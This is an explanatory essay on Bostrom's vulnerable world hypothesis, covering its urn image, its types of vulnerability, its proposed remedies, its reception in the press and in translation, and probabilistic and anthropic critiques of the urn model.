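# How the vulnerable world hypothesis and its black-ball image were received in scholarship and policy

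## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis say, and what does it recommend?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that if technology continues to develop, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world order changes in specified ways. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which the journal *Global Policy* published in November 2019.

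Bostrom opens the paper by likening human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or mixed blessings). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which he defines as a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". He attributes this to luck rather than careful technology policy, and notes that humanity cannot put a ball back.

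### Easy nukes

Bostrom illustrates a black ball with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had called the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions "moonshine". The remark annoyed Szilard, who went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction along the way. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

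In this version, Szilard sees at once that he must keep the discovery secret, but few of his colleagues will stop publishing without a reason, and giving them one would spread the secret. He goes to Einstein, the two write to President Roosevelt (as they did in fact), and the government bans nuclear physics outside a few secure facilities. University departments close, but some of their idle physicists work out what the danger is, and some of those talk. Spies and disgruntled employees leak the secret, and scientists abroad discover it independently. The government could restrict the materials instead, but no civilization can do without metal, and a ban on making glass would still leave old glass scattered across the landscape. Eventually somebody destroys a city, and then others do, out of nihilism or revenge, for ransom, or just to see what happens. The society that survives has no electricity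 or glass, and it uses paid informants, police raids on private homes and summary execution for possessing banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb, but the knowledge survives and would be available to anyone who rebuilt civilization.

The story is not evidence that such a technology exists, since physics ruled this one out. It illustrates only that a later invention might lack an obstacle like the one that has helped to keep nuclear weapons out of private hands. When Szilard took his walk, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to build, and no government's decision made it hard. The obstacle is a fact about fissile material that physicists learned only afterwards.

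### The hypothesis and its terms

In terms of the image, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's more exact version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has "sufficiently" left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

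That condition describes the present world. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out a prohibited act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. The world also has limited capacity for global governance and no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, it contains many actors with the full range of human motives. Many act largely for money, power, status or convenience, but a very few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they badly harmed themselves by doing so.

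Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the lack of any government above states. Bostrom's term also covers gaps in state control within well-run countries, where murders still happen even though the state tries to prevent them. Societies can tolerate this as long as a murderer can kill only a few people.

Bostrom defines the devastation of civilization as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. This threshold is high by historical standards. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the world's people, and world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. But the threshold is low for writing on existential risk, which deals with human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom mentions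 an existential version of the hypothesis but leaves it aside. He wants to know when the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic political change, and he expects that people who distrust state surveillance or value national sovereignty would accept such change to prevent harm well short of extinction.

A technology that killed a sixth of humanity and left the rest to rebuild would satisfy the exact version of the hypothesis, although few people would say that it had destroyed the civilization that invented it. The exact version is therefore weaker than the black-ball image. It is also broader, because Bostrom uses "technology" to cover institutional designs, ideologies and ideas as well as devices.

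The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed. A discovery creates a vulnerability, which can end if a protective technology arrives or if people lose the means of destruction. While the vulnerability lasts, the world may still avoid catastrophe by changing the default condition enough, which Bostrom calls stabilization.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by what turns a capability into a catastrophe. In a Type-1 vulnerability, which "easy nukes" illustrates, mass destruction has become so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape, and the case might fall short of the threshold. If the same group could in a year make a pathogen that kills billions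 from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough, and he thinks it would probably come within a few years. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he judges that both would likely have used them.

If each attack destroys only one city, devastation takes hundreds of attackers, but they need not know of one another. If any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to carry out such an attack, a large enough population will contain many people who do. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to and could not be deterred by any punishment, which comes to more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

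Type 2 doesn't require unusual people. In Type-2a, "safe first strike", a few powerful actors have the means to devastate civilization and face incentives to use them. The example is again nuclear. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had forces, especially missile submarines, that could survive an attack and strike back, and many strategists credit these forces with stabilizing the Cold War. Bostrom imagines that submarines had instead been easy to track, that one nuclear explosion could wreck other warheads over a wide area, and that nobody could detect a launch in time to respond. The side that struck first would survive more or less intact, and the other would be destroyed. Either government might then attack without wanting war, because it feared that the other, out of the same fear, might go first. In a note Bostrom adds that a race to build superintelligent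 machines could take this form, if the leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

Type-2b, "worse global warming", involves many weak actors instead of a few powerful ones. In this scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so the world faces a rise of 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. Fossil fuels are also more plentiful and clean energy is more expensive. Drivers and electricity users together wreck civilization, although each does no appreciable harm alone and has an everyday reason to continue.

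The two kinds of motive have to be kept apart because they become dangerous at different numbers of capable actors. A Type-1 danger depends on how widely the capability spreads. If only one in a million of those able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do so, a handful of nuclear powers would be no great worry, because almost certainly none of them would strike. If a billion people had the ability, the same proportion would yield a thousand attackers. A Type-2a danger can exist when only two governments have the capability, because it arises from an incentive that would sway normal people.

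Bostrom adds a Type-0 vulnerability to cover accidents. He draws on Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. Scientists had expected a yield of 6 megatons, but it was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations had indicated that it would not. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky the mistake was in the yield calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

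He nevertheless rejects atmospheric ignition as a clear example of a Type-0 vulnerability, in which even well-coordinated actors would go ahead, wrongly expecting more benefit than harm. Had the Manhattan Project's leaders known of a 1 per cent risk, they might have tested anyway for fear of a German bomb, and the disaster would then have come partly from rivalry, as in Type-2a. He prefers the case of "surprising strangelets", in which a high-energy physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists put the chance of this at practically zero, but their analysis, like the Castle Bravo calculation, could contain a hidden flaw.

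### Restricting technology and changing motives

Because the vulnerability depends on both the default condition and the progress of technology, Bostrom considers four ways to reduce it: restrict technological development, change the distribution of human motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance. He thinks the first two have only limited promise.

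Stopping technological development in general would mean stopping inventive activity nearly everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic and thinks that, if it could be done, the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favors narrower restraint. For example, he would discourage research on laser isotope separation, which could let a country enrich uranium with less energy and in a smaller plant. The research would make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it would weaken the obstacle that made real nuclear weapons hard to build.

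Bostrom suggests that halving the residual by changing people's motives would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Some Type-1 technologies would need only one willing user anywhere in the world, so shrinking the residual would not help unless it fell to zero. Others might need hundreds. Bostrom treats the required number as uncertain over several orders of magnitude, with roughly equal probability for each. For example, suppose the residual numbers 8,000 and the number of attackers needed is between one and 8,000, with equal probability for each tenfold step. Cutting the residual to 4,000 averts disaster only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000. The probability of that is log 2 divided by log 8,000, or about 8 per cent.

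The prospects are no better for Type-2b. One example is an action that saves each person who takes it some share of annual income, but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt enough people. If moral improvement raised the saving needed to tempt them from 1 to 2 per cent, it would help only where the actual saving fell between those figures. He sees more hope for Type-2a, where a change of attitude in a few governments could matter a great deal. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

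The more familiar safeguards are not a general solution either. Censorship does not prevent others from making the same discovery independently, and controls on materials fail when the materials are already widely available. Deterrence fails against people who accept any consequence to themselves, and one laboratory's caution does not stop another from going ahead.

### Differential technological development

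Bostrom formulated a principle in 2002 that falls between halting technology and letting it run: slow dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up those that protect against them. The principle is useful even to someone who believes that people will eventually build everything that can be built, because the order of arrival still matters. A defence is worth more if it comes before the weapon, and if it can't, a shorter gap is better than a longer one. Bostrom would boost disease surveillance and methods for detecting secret weapons programmes, and he would hesitate to accelerate DNA synthesis machines. Applying the principle requires some advance clue to what an invention will do. The original urn image provides no such clue, so he amends it to include one. He does not offer the principle as a remedy for lasting vulnerabilities, where means of protection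 are much harder to develop than means of destruction or where the attacker keeps the advantage even once technology has reached its limits.

Later writers have made the principle more like a method. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, treat it as one of several approaches to governing innovation. They argue that its usefulness depends on whether people can anticipate what a technology will do and change when it arrives, and they find that both are sometimes possible. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, sorts the technologies worth speeding up into three groups. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as the electronic locks that the United States began fitting to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s did. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the risky technology, and he puts seat belts and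 airbags in this group. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

Sandberg's review of past bans bears on Bostrom's doubts about restricting technology. He finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved. None of the bans he reviewed was completely effective. "Easy nukes" would be the worst case by these criteria, since anyone could build the bomb at home. Sandberg therefore puts more weight on accelerating protective technologies, because one willing funder is enough to develop them, whereas withholding a dangerous technology requires agreement from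 everyone able to develop it.

Foresight remains the weak point. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers later used it in designing a stealth bomber. Breadth of coverage is another difficulty. *Defensive acceleration*, a more recent, related idea, would rely on protective technologies to contain the misuse of widely available, lightly regulated AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers it unlikely to succeed, because defence would have to work in every relevant domain and against every weapon of mass destruction. Bostrom wanted something more general for a similar reason.

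### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom uses "preventive policing" to mean a state's ability to stop any individual or small group, with extremely high reliability, from carrying out a highly illegal act. It addresses Type 1 vulnerabilities. He illustrates it with the "High-tech Panopticon", a society in which everybody wears a device whose cameras and microphones feed continuous automated monitoring. He uses "global governance" to mean the ability to solve the gravest problems between states, even when some states have strong reasons to break an agreement or refuse to sign one.

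Domestic policing does little about Type-2a vulnerabilities, because a government with perfect control of its own citizens can still launch a first strike. It may even do harm, since the bloodiest wars between states have relied on the modern state's power to tax, conscript and persuade. "Worse global warming" also requires global governance, so that no country can leave the cost of cutting emissions to the others. It hardly requires intense surveillance, because emissions build up slowly and authorities can penalize polluters after the fact. Some dangers would require both global governance and intensive policing. If any malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would put all the others at risk.

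Global governance in this sense does not have to be a world government. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one superpower dominant enough to impose a stabilization scheme in an emergency would be satisfactory, and the argument does not require states to cooperate on lesser matters. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a 2021 restatement for the magazine *Aeon*, Bostrom and van der Merwe allow for a world government, a hegemon or a highly robust system of cooperation between states, and take no stand on which would be best.

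Bostrom also doubts that the world can safely wait until a black ball comes into view before acting. Negotiating a treaty or building a monitoring system takes years, and there might be only hours or days of warning.

### General protection and partial measures

One of the two levels of recommendation is general protection, a capacity to deal with most black balls, whatever they turn out to be. For inventions that put mass destruction within anyone's reach, Bostrom writes that civilization "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". In some scenarios, the system would have to be in place before the invention arrives. Bostrom is describing here what general protection would require, without saying whether it would be worth the drawbacks.

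Bostrom's advice on partial protection, which covers a single domain, is concrete and mostly about biology. Laboratories could run background checks on staff in certain kinds of work and monitor them more closely. Suppliers could follow tighter know-your-customer rules, which require sellers to establish who is buying. A small number of closely monitored providers could synthesize DNA to order, instead of everybody being able to buy a synthesis machine. Governments could license amateur genetic engineering and improve the channels for whistleblowers, and funding bodies could ask whether a line of research might lower the skill that a future bioterrorist needs. Bostrom and van der Merwe would also give the Biological Weapons Convention more money and the verification powers it lacks.

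Bostrom thinks anyone trying to stabilize civilization might prudently start with such measures. He warns that they protect against certain kinds of scenarios, perhaps only for a time, and that fundamental changes in policing and governance may be the only way to gain a general ability to stabilize civilization.

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He takes the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance to be roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis, but he gives no figure for that probability. He claims only a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen both capacities, meaning one that counts in their favour but that other considerations may outweigh. He mentions, for example, that surveillance could shield despots from rebellion and that a captured world government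 might end political progress everywhere. He deliberately says little about such drawbacks because they are already well known, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance". Bostrom and van der Merwe likewise do not assert that the hypothesis is true or judge the overall balance.

Bostrom gives a reason to favour policies such as a global panopticon, and writes that such policies should look more favourable once people take it into account. Other reasons may outweigh this one, so it is an overstatement to report that he calls for a panopticon, though he does more than describe a possibility.

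### Image, hypothesis, classification, policy

A reader can accept some parts of the paper and reject others. People can use the urn image to talk about any dangerous invention without believing that a black ball exists. The hypothesis is a claim about where technology leads, and it does not depend on the urn; its exact version mentions neither balls nor colours. The classification would still apply if the hypothesis were refuted, since first-strike incentives and shared pollution are real problems at scales far below the devastation of civilization. The policy conclusions are even less closely tied to the hypothesis. A health official can favour monitoring DNA synthesis without having an opinion on the hypothesis, and a civil libertarian can think the hypothesis is probably true but that permanent universal surveillance would be worse than the risk.

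## How did the argument spread, and how often is it cited?

Bostrom posted his argument on his personal website as a working paper in 2018, about a year before a journal published it. Journalists were writing about it by November 2018, so the first articles for general readers describe a draft.

Some early readers saw only extracts of the paper. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the paper's headings, a few definitions and the conclusion. The poster had skimmed the paper, doubted there would be time to read the rest, and copied the conclusion because it seemed more readable than the abstract. Readers of the post therefore saw a caveat that is missing from the abstract: Bostrom has not settled whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be desirable all things considered.

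Other early readers worried that the High-tech Panopticon was too memorable. One suggested rewriting the passage in a drier style to make it harder for the media to attack, but the published version is still vivid.

### Press coverage in 2018 and 2019

The journalist Kelsey Piper gave the fullest early account in *How technological progress is making it likelier than ever that humans will destroy ourselves* (Piper, 2018), written for Vox. She covered most of the argument, including the urn, "easy nukes", the role of luck in the history of nuclear testing, the types of vulnerability, differential technological development and the two political remedies. She also included objections of her own and from the economist Robin Hanson.

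*Vanity Fair* followed nine days later, on 28 November 2018, with an article by Nick Bilton. Its headline referred to "the 'Black Ball' Hypothesis" and raised the question of whether gene editing was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins that same week. In biology, Bostrom fears a tool that lets anybody with basic training kill millions. Editing embryos is remote from that fear, but gene editing as a laboratory technique is closer to it. Replacing "vulnerable world" with "black ball" also shifted the emphasis from a civilization and how it is organized to an invention.

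The political conclusions were also in the headlines by the end of that year. On 25 December, *Analytics India Magazine* attributed to Bostrom the view that establishing a world government could avoid an "AI doomsday". In the paper, AI is only one of several possible sources of danger, and Bostrom would accept arrangements other than a world government.

In April 2019 Bostrom discussed the argument on stage with Chris Anderson, head of the conference organization TED. TED titled the recording *How civilization could destroy itself – and 4 ways we could prevent it*. The paper also gives four responses: restricting technology, changing motives, policing and global governance. Several of the headlines that followed mentioned only surveillance, which falls under policing. Futurism's headline on 19 April was "Professor: Total surveillance is the only way to save humanity". Business Insider reported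 more cautiously that an Oxford philosopher "thinks mass surveillance might be the only way to save humanity from doom". Oxford's student newspaper *Cherwell* wrote that surveillance could save people from extinction. The Organic Prepper, a survivalist website, gave equal prominence to global government.

The Futurism headline presents a conditional claim as unconditional, since Bostrom ties near-total surveillance mainly to one class of invention, which may not exist. His argument also supports only an ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and other forms of monitoring only so far as they help create that ability. *Cherwell*'s reference to "extinction" overstates the harm, since the hypothesis sets a much lower threshold.

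Reporters probably chose the panopticon because Bostrom described it in vivid detail and wrote no comparable scene for global governance. He calls the wearable device a "freedom tag", and anything suspicious goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP, and he thinks savings on ordinary policing, courts and prisons would plausibly exceed the cost. For the 7.7 billion people then alive, that comes to about $1.1 trillion, which was under 1 per cent of world GDP adjusted for price differences between countries, but slightly over it at market exchange rates.

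Some coverage that spring opened with a subject other than surveillance. RealClearBooks' *Technology That Could End Humanity* (2019), Klint Finley's article for *Wired*, begins with Thomas Malthus, who predicted in 1798 that population would outrun food production. Farming techniques staved off that famine, but some of them also eroded soil and contributed to climate change, which now makes farming harder. Finley cites a World Resources Institute forecast that food producers will need to supply 56 per cent more calories by 2050. In the terms of the urn, this is a story about grey balls, where one invention creates a problem that the next has to solve. It is a gentler introduction than "easy nukes", and it leaves out the danger specific to a black ball, that civilization may not survive to look for the next invention.

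### The journal article and the translations

*Global Policy* published Bostrom's article online in September 2019 and in its November issue. Bostrom thanks three anonymous referees, audiences at several workshops and lectures, and many commenters, including a Chris Anderson. The European Research Council helped fund the work. Wiley, the publisher, made the article free to read under a licence that also allows non-commercial reuse.

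The journal version lists four "policy implications" directly after the abstract. One contains the sentence about "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", so someone who reads only the first page will see the most drastic requirement in the paper. The list also recommends partial measures in biology and stronger ways of resolving international disputes.

Suhrkamp published Bostrom's *Die verwundbare Welt* (2020), a 112-page paperback translated into German by Jan-Erik Strasser, in July of that year. Strasser translated the working paper, and his version has a different first page, which goes straight from the abstract to the urn without the list of policy implications.

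The German abstract is also milder than the English one in the journal. The English describes a world in which, at some level of technology, civilization "almost certainly gets devastated by default". The German omits "almost certainly" and "by default", though it keeps the condition about leaving the semi-anarchic state. It translates "preventive policing" as *Präventionsmaßnahmen*, "preventive measures", which need not involve the police, although the chapter on the subject does use the German term for police work. The translation of "easy nukes" mistakenly says that the survivors no longer need electricity or glass, whereas in the English they live without them because both are too dangerous to allow.

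Xiaohu Zhu translated version 3.15 of the working paper into Chinese, as Bostrom's *弱势世界假设* (2018). Zhu translated "vulnerable" in the title as 弱势, which usually means "disadvantaged" or "in a weak position" and is used in the Chinese phrase for disadvantaged social groups. Zhu's foreword also uses 脆弱, "fragile", which is closer to Bostrom's meaning. Hussein Abdul Ghani Ebraheem translated the journal text of Bostrom (2019) into Arabic and included the policy implications. English, Chinese and Arabic readers therefore have slightly different documents, and the difference is greatest at the opening, the part people are most likely to read.

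### The *Aeon* essay

Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe adapted the paper into an essay for *Aeon* in February 2021. The audio company Curio narrated the essay, and a separate series called Radio Bostrom includes a narration of the original paper.

The essay covers the same topics as the paper in the same order, from the urn through Szilard's discovery, the nuclear first strike and the warmer planet to policing and global governance. It keeps the panopticon, and explains the Orwellian vocabulary in the main text rather than in a note. Bostrom and van der Merwe also kept the warning against waiting for a danger to become obvious, and the refusal to judge whether the arguments for surveillance and global governance outweigh those against.

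The essay leaves out most of the detail that makes the hypothesis precise. It doesn't mention the "semi-anarchic default condition" or give a numerical threshold for devastation. It gives only the informal version, in which civilization almost certainly "gets destroyed" at some level of technology unless policing or global governance reaches an unprecedented level. Readers could reasonably take "gets destroyed" to mean extinction. The essay also omits accidents as a separate type of vulnerability, the examples of Castle Bravo and strangelets, and the changes to the urn that would give inventors some clue to a ball's colour before they draw it.

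The essay also omits the principle of differential technological development. Bostrom's paper rejects a general halt to technology but recommends slowing particular dangerous lines of research before it turns to policing and governance. The essay rejects a general halt, then rejects re-engineering human nature, and says "That leaves two options". A reader who has not seen the paper may therefore think that the only choice is between stopping all invention and accepting much stronger political control. The essay later recommends restricting access to some biological instruments and information, but presents this as a partial solution to start with.

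The essay is softer in tone. In "easy nukes", the authorities now detain people indefinitely for possessing banned materials instead of executing them on the spot. The essay omits the $140 estimate and the suggestion that the panopticon might pay for itself. It describes worldwide surveillance and an institution able to overrule any state, then concedes that "None of this seems very appealing".

Some claims became stronger when the paper was shortened into the essay. The paper says a black ball destroys its inventors "invariably or by default", while the essay says only "invariably". Taken literally, that would make every precaution useless, yet the essay discusses precautions at length. The essay also says that halving the apocalyptic residual would not halve the risk from "easy nukes" scenarios, because in many cases one person could devastate civilization alone. In the paper's scenario,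 one person destroys one city, and devastating civilization takes hundreds of attackers. The last sentence changed too. The paper says that fundamental changes in policing and governance may be the only way to gain "a general ability" to stabilize civilization. The essay says such changes might be the only way to stabilize it, which makes partial measures sound less useful than they do in the paper.

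The website ArtsJournal then shortened the essay further. Its extract from *Aeon* contains only the urn passage, including the word "invariably" in the definition of a black ball, and leaves out the hypothesis and both remedies.

### What a citation count can measure

No single figure shows how often the argument has been cited, partly because writers may cite the 2018 working paper, the 2019 article, the 2020 German book or the 2021 essay. An index that matches references by the article's identifying number will miss citations of the other three texts. An index that matches by title may count the working paper and the article together but still miss the German book.

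Indexes also cover different literatures. Google Scholar has broad coverage that includes theses and unpublished papers. Crossref relies on reference lists submitted by publishers, and Web of Science covers selected journals. RePEc, which has a record for Bostrom's article, indexes economics research, so its total would miss much of the discussion in philosophy and biosecurity. A difference between two indexes' totals may therefore reflect their coverage more than any change in the paper's influence, and a total means little without the name of the index and the date.

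Breaking a citation total down by field is of limited help because indexes usually assign a field to the journal, so an article on laboratory safety in an ethics journal may count as philosophy. Scholarly indexes also leave out newspaper articles, forum posts and many official reports, although many people outside universities heard of the argument through them. Every citation counts as one, whether the author devotes a chapter to the hypothesis, attacks it, or lists it with six other papers at the end of a sentence.

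### Mention, use, endorsement and parallel

It is more informative to read the citing work and see how its author used the paper. An author may mention it in passing, use its concepts to reason about something, or endorse its policy conclusions. A similar policy that someone reached without drawing on Bostrom is a parallel. These grades do not measure quality, and a hostile critic who works through the hypothesis makes more use of it than an admirer who only names it.

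*Book Review: Deep Utopia*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions the hypothesis in passing. Introducing Bostrom's later book about a future in which technology has solved humanity's problems, the reviewer recalls that he had argued that "we were living in a 'vulnerable world'". The reviewer uses the phrase only to identify Bostrom to readers, and it is slightly wrong because Bostrom leaves open whether the world is vulnerable.

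Hanson gets this point right in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical response on his blog. He also uses the paper, taking up "easy nukes" and asking whether small groups really are becoming able to do more damage.

Michael Nielsen (2023), then at the Astera Institute, a research organization, discusses the hypothesis more sympathetically. In his notes on it, he calls the paper important and opens with a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan on why humanity has seen no sign of other civilizations. One possible answer is that advanced civilizations destroy themselves, as one might expect if most of them eventually drew a black ball. Sagan thought such despair premature. Nielsen places the hypothesis beside this older problem and so treats it as something to investigate, which does not commit him to Bostrom's remedies.

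Agreeing that technology is dangerous is not enough to count as endorsing the argument. Zhu's foreword to the Chinese text of Bostrom's paper does appear to endorse it, because Zhu writes that "we need to improve" preventive policing and global governance. Zhu may have meant only to summarize the paper, but the sentence presents its policy conclusion as correct without Bostrom's qualifications, and a Chinese reader would see the sentence before reaching them.

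A policy's similarity to Bostrom's recommendations is weak evidence of his influence, because many of the measures he recommends are older than his paper. The United States government, for example, issued guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA in 2010, eight years before the working paper appeared. A later screening rule might owe something to Bostrom, but the resemblance alone cannot show it. Stronger evidence would be a citation, a borrowed term such as "black ball", or an account from the people who drafted the rule.

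## Is drawing balls from an urn a good model of invention?

In the urn image, nobody knows a ball's colour until it is drawn, each ball's colour is fixed beforehand, and no ball can be put back. Bostrom concedes in the paper's first note that the metaphor "has important limitations", and he later amends it.

The rule that a drawn ball cannot go back in the urn is truer of knowing how to make a technology than of using it. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, so governments phased them out under the Montreal Protocol. Chemists still know how to make them. Phasing out a technology can work when the harm takes years of mass production. It would not help in the "easy nukes" scenario, where an attacker needs little besides the knowledge.

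Bostrom writes that if the urn holds a black ball and research continues, "we will eventually reach it and pull it out". That would be true if the urn held a limited number of balls. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that matter and information can be arranged in exponentially many ways, so nobody will ever discover most possible technologies. A black ball could therefore stay in the urn forever. The hypothesis would then be true in its urn form but could be false in its exact version, which requires humanity to attain the dangerous capabilities.

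Researchers who study innovation mathematically use urns whose contents change. In the model behind *Interacting Innovation processes* (2023), a colour stands for a distinct novelty, not for benefit or harm. Whenever somebody draws a colour for the first time, several new colours go into the urn. If the urn starts with ten undrawn colours and each first draw adds three, there are twelve undrawn colours after one draw. If Bostrom's urn worked this way, inspecting every ball in it today would not rule out a black ball tomorrow, because one invention can make others possible.

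### Bostrom's amendments

Differential technological development requires some clue to a ball's colour before it is drawn, so Bostrom suggests that the balls differ in texture and that texture correlates with colour. If rough balls are more likely to be black, a funder who feels one has a reason to hesitate, though some rough balls will turn out white.

Bostrom also imagines elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling on one drags others along. DNA synthesis machines, for example, are useful in themselves but would make several more dangerous inventions easier to reach. He calls the urn "highly tubular" because some technologies have to come before others, and no society is likely to use jet planes and flint axes together. Without some such order, nobody could try to develop a defence before the weapon it counters.

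Finally, Bostrom replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors, all reaching into the urn "in hopes of gold and glory, and citations". This makes restraint much harder. If each of 100 laboratories independently has a 1 per cent chance of publishing a dangerous result, the chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent. Scientists often conclude that they may as well go ahead, since somebody else will. Bostrom replies that work which made no difference to the date of a discovery would be a waste of time and money. If the work does bring the date forward, even a month could matter when a technology is dangerous until a defence arrives.

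With these changes, invention looks more like a search along branching paths than a series of random draws. Bostrom's remark that humanity has "just been lucky" relies on the random-draw model, however, and simple arithmetic shows how much support that model could give it.

### What a run of safe draws can show

If every draw has the same chance, q, of producing a black ball, the chance of n safe draws in a row is (1−q)^n, so a small risk per draw becomes a large one over many draws. If q is 1 per cent, a civilization has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 draws and less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 500.

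Nobody knows q, but it can be estimated from the record. If every value of q between 0 and 1 seems equally likely before the first draw, the average chance of n safe draws is 1/(n+1), and the average chance of n+m safe draws is 1/(n+m+1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of m more safe draws after n safe ones, which is (n+1)/(n+m+1). After 1,000 safe draws, the chance that the next is black is only about one in 1,000, but the chance that the next 1,000 are all safe is about one half, and the chance that the next 9,000 are all safe is about one in ten.

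This apparently strong support for worrying depends largely on the starting assumption. Spreading belief evenly over all values of q gives no weight to the possibility that q is exactly zero, so it assumes that a black ball will eventually turn up. Someone who started with a 50 per cent chance that the urn had no black ball, and spread the rest of their belief evenly over the other values of q, would be 99.9 per cent sure after 1,000 safe draws that it had none.

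That confidence also depends on assuming an even spread for q, which makes tiny risks very improbable from the start. A thousand safe draws are little evidence against a risk of one in 100,000. Suppose instead that, if there is a black ball, q is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between one in a million and one. (Bostrom reasons this way about how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization.) The same 1,000 safe draws then raise the probability of a harmless urn only from 50 to 69 per cent.

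Inventions are also hard to count as draws, and they differ in how much harm they could do. It is unclear whether the transistor counts as one draw or several hundred, and no version of the plough could have killed a sixth of humanity. If only inventions that release great energy or alter living things are relevant, the record may consist of a few dozen draws since the 1940s. In that case, a long history of harmless tools is weak evidence about whether the next pathogen will be harmless.

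### A record that only survivors can read

A safe record is also hard to interpret because, if destroyed civilizations leave no historians, every historian will belong to a civilization that has survived so far. If 1,000 civilizations each face a 1 per cent risk of destruction per draw, about 366 will be left after 100 draws, and each will have an unbroken record of safe inventions. So will every civilization whose urn was harmless all along.

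*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) presents a toy model of this effect for natural disasters. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the probability that observers would exist today if it had. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that existing observers have the catastrophe in their past is PQ/(1−P+PQ). If P is one half and Q is one tenth, this is about 9 per cent, so observers who estimated the risk from their own past would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) concluded that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented them from existing.

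Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that nobody could find such a catastrophe in their own past, but disputes that this biases estimates made from the historical record. Much depends on whether survival counts as evidence. A civilization facing a 1 per cent risk on each draw had only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 draws, whereas one with a harmless urn was certain to last. A safe record therefore favours the harmless urn if observers may treat their own existence as something that might not have happened, but it favours neither urn if they must take their existence for granted.

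The disagreement matters most for extinction. A disaster at Bostrom's threshold for devastation would leave 85 per cent of humanity alive. Even if Q is set at 0.85 to allow for each person's chance of dying, the toy model's error is a factor of only about 1.1 when P is one half. The absence of any such disaster is therefore fairly ordinary evidence about the inventions made so far. Smaller disasters also leave witnesses. Bostrom mentions the Easter Islanders and the Ancestral Puebloans, who may have caused their own collapse by cutting down their forests.

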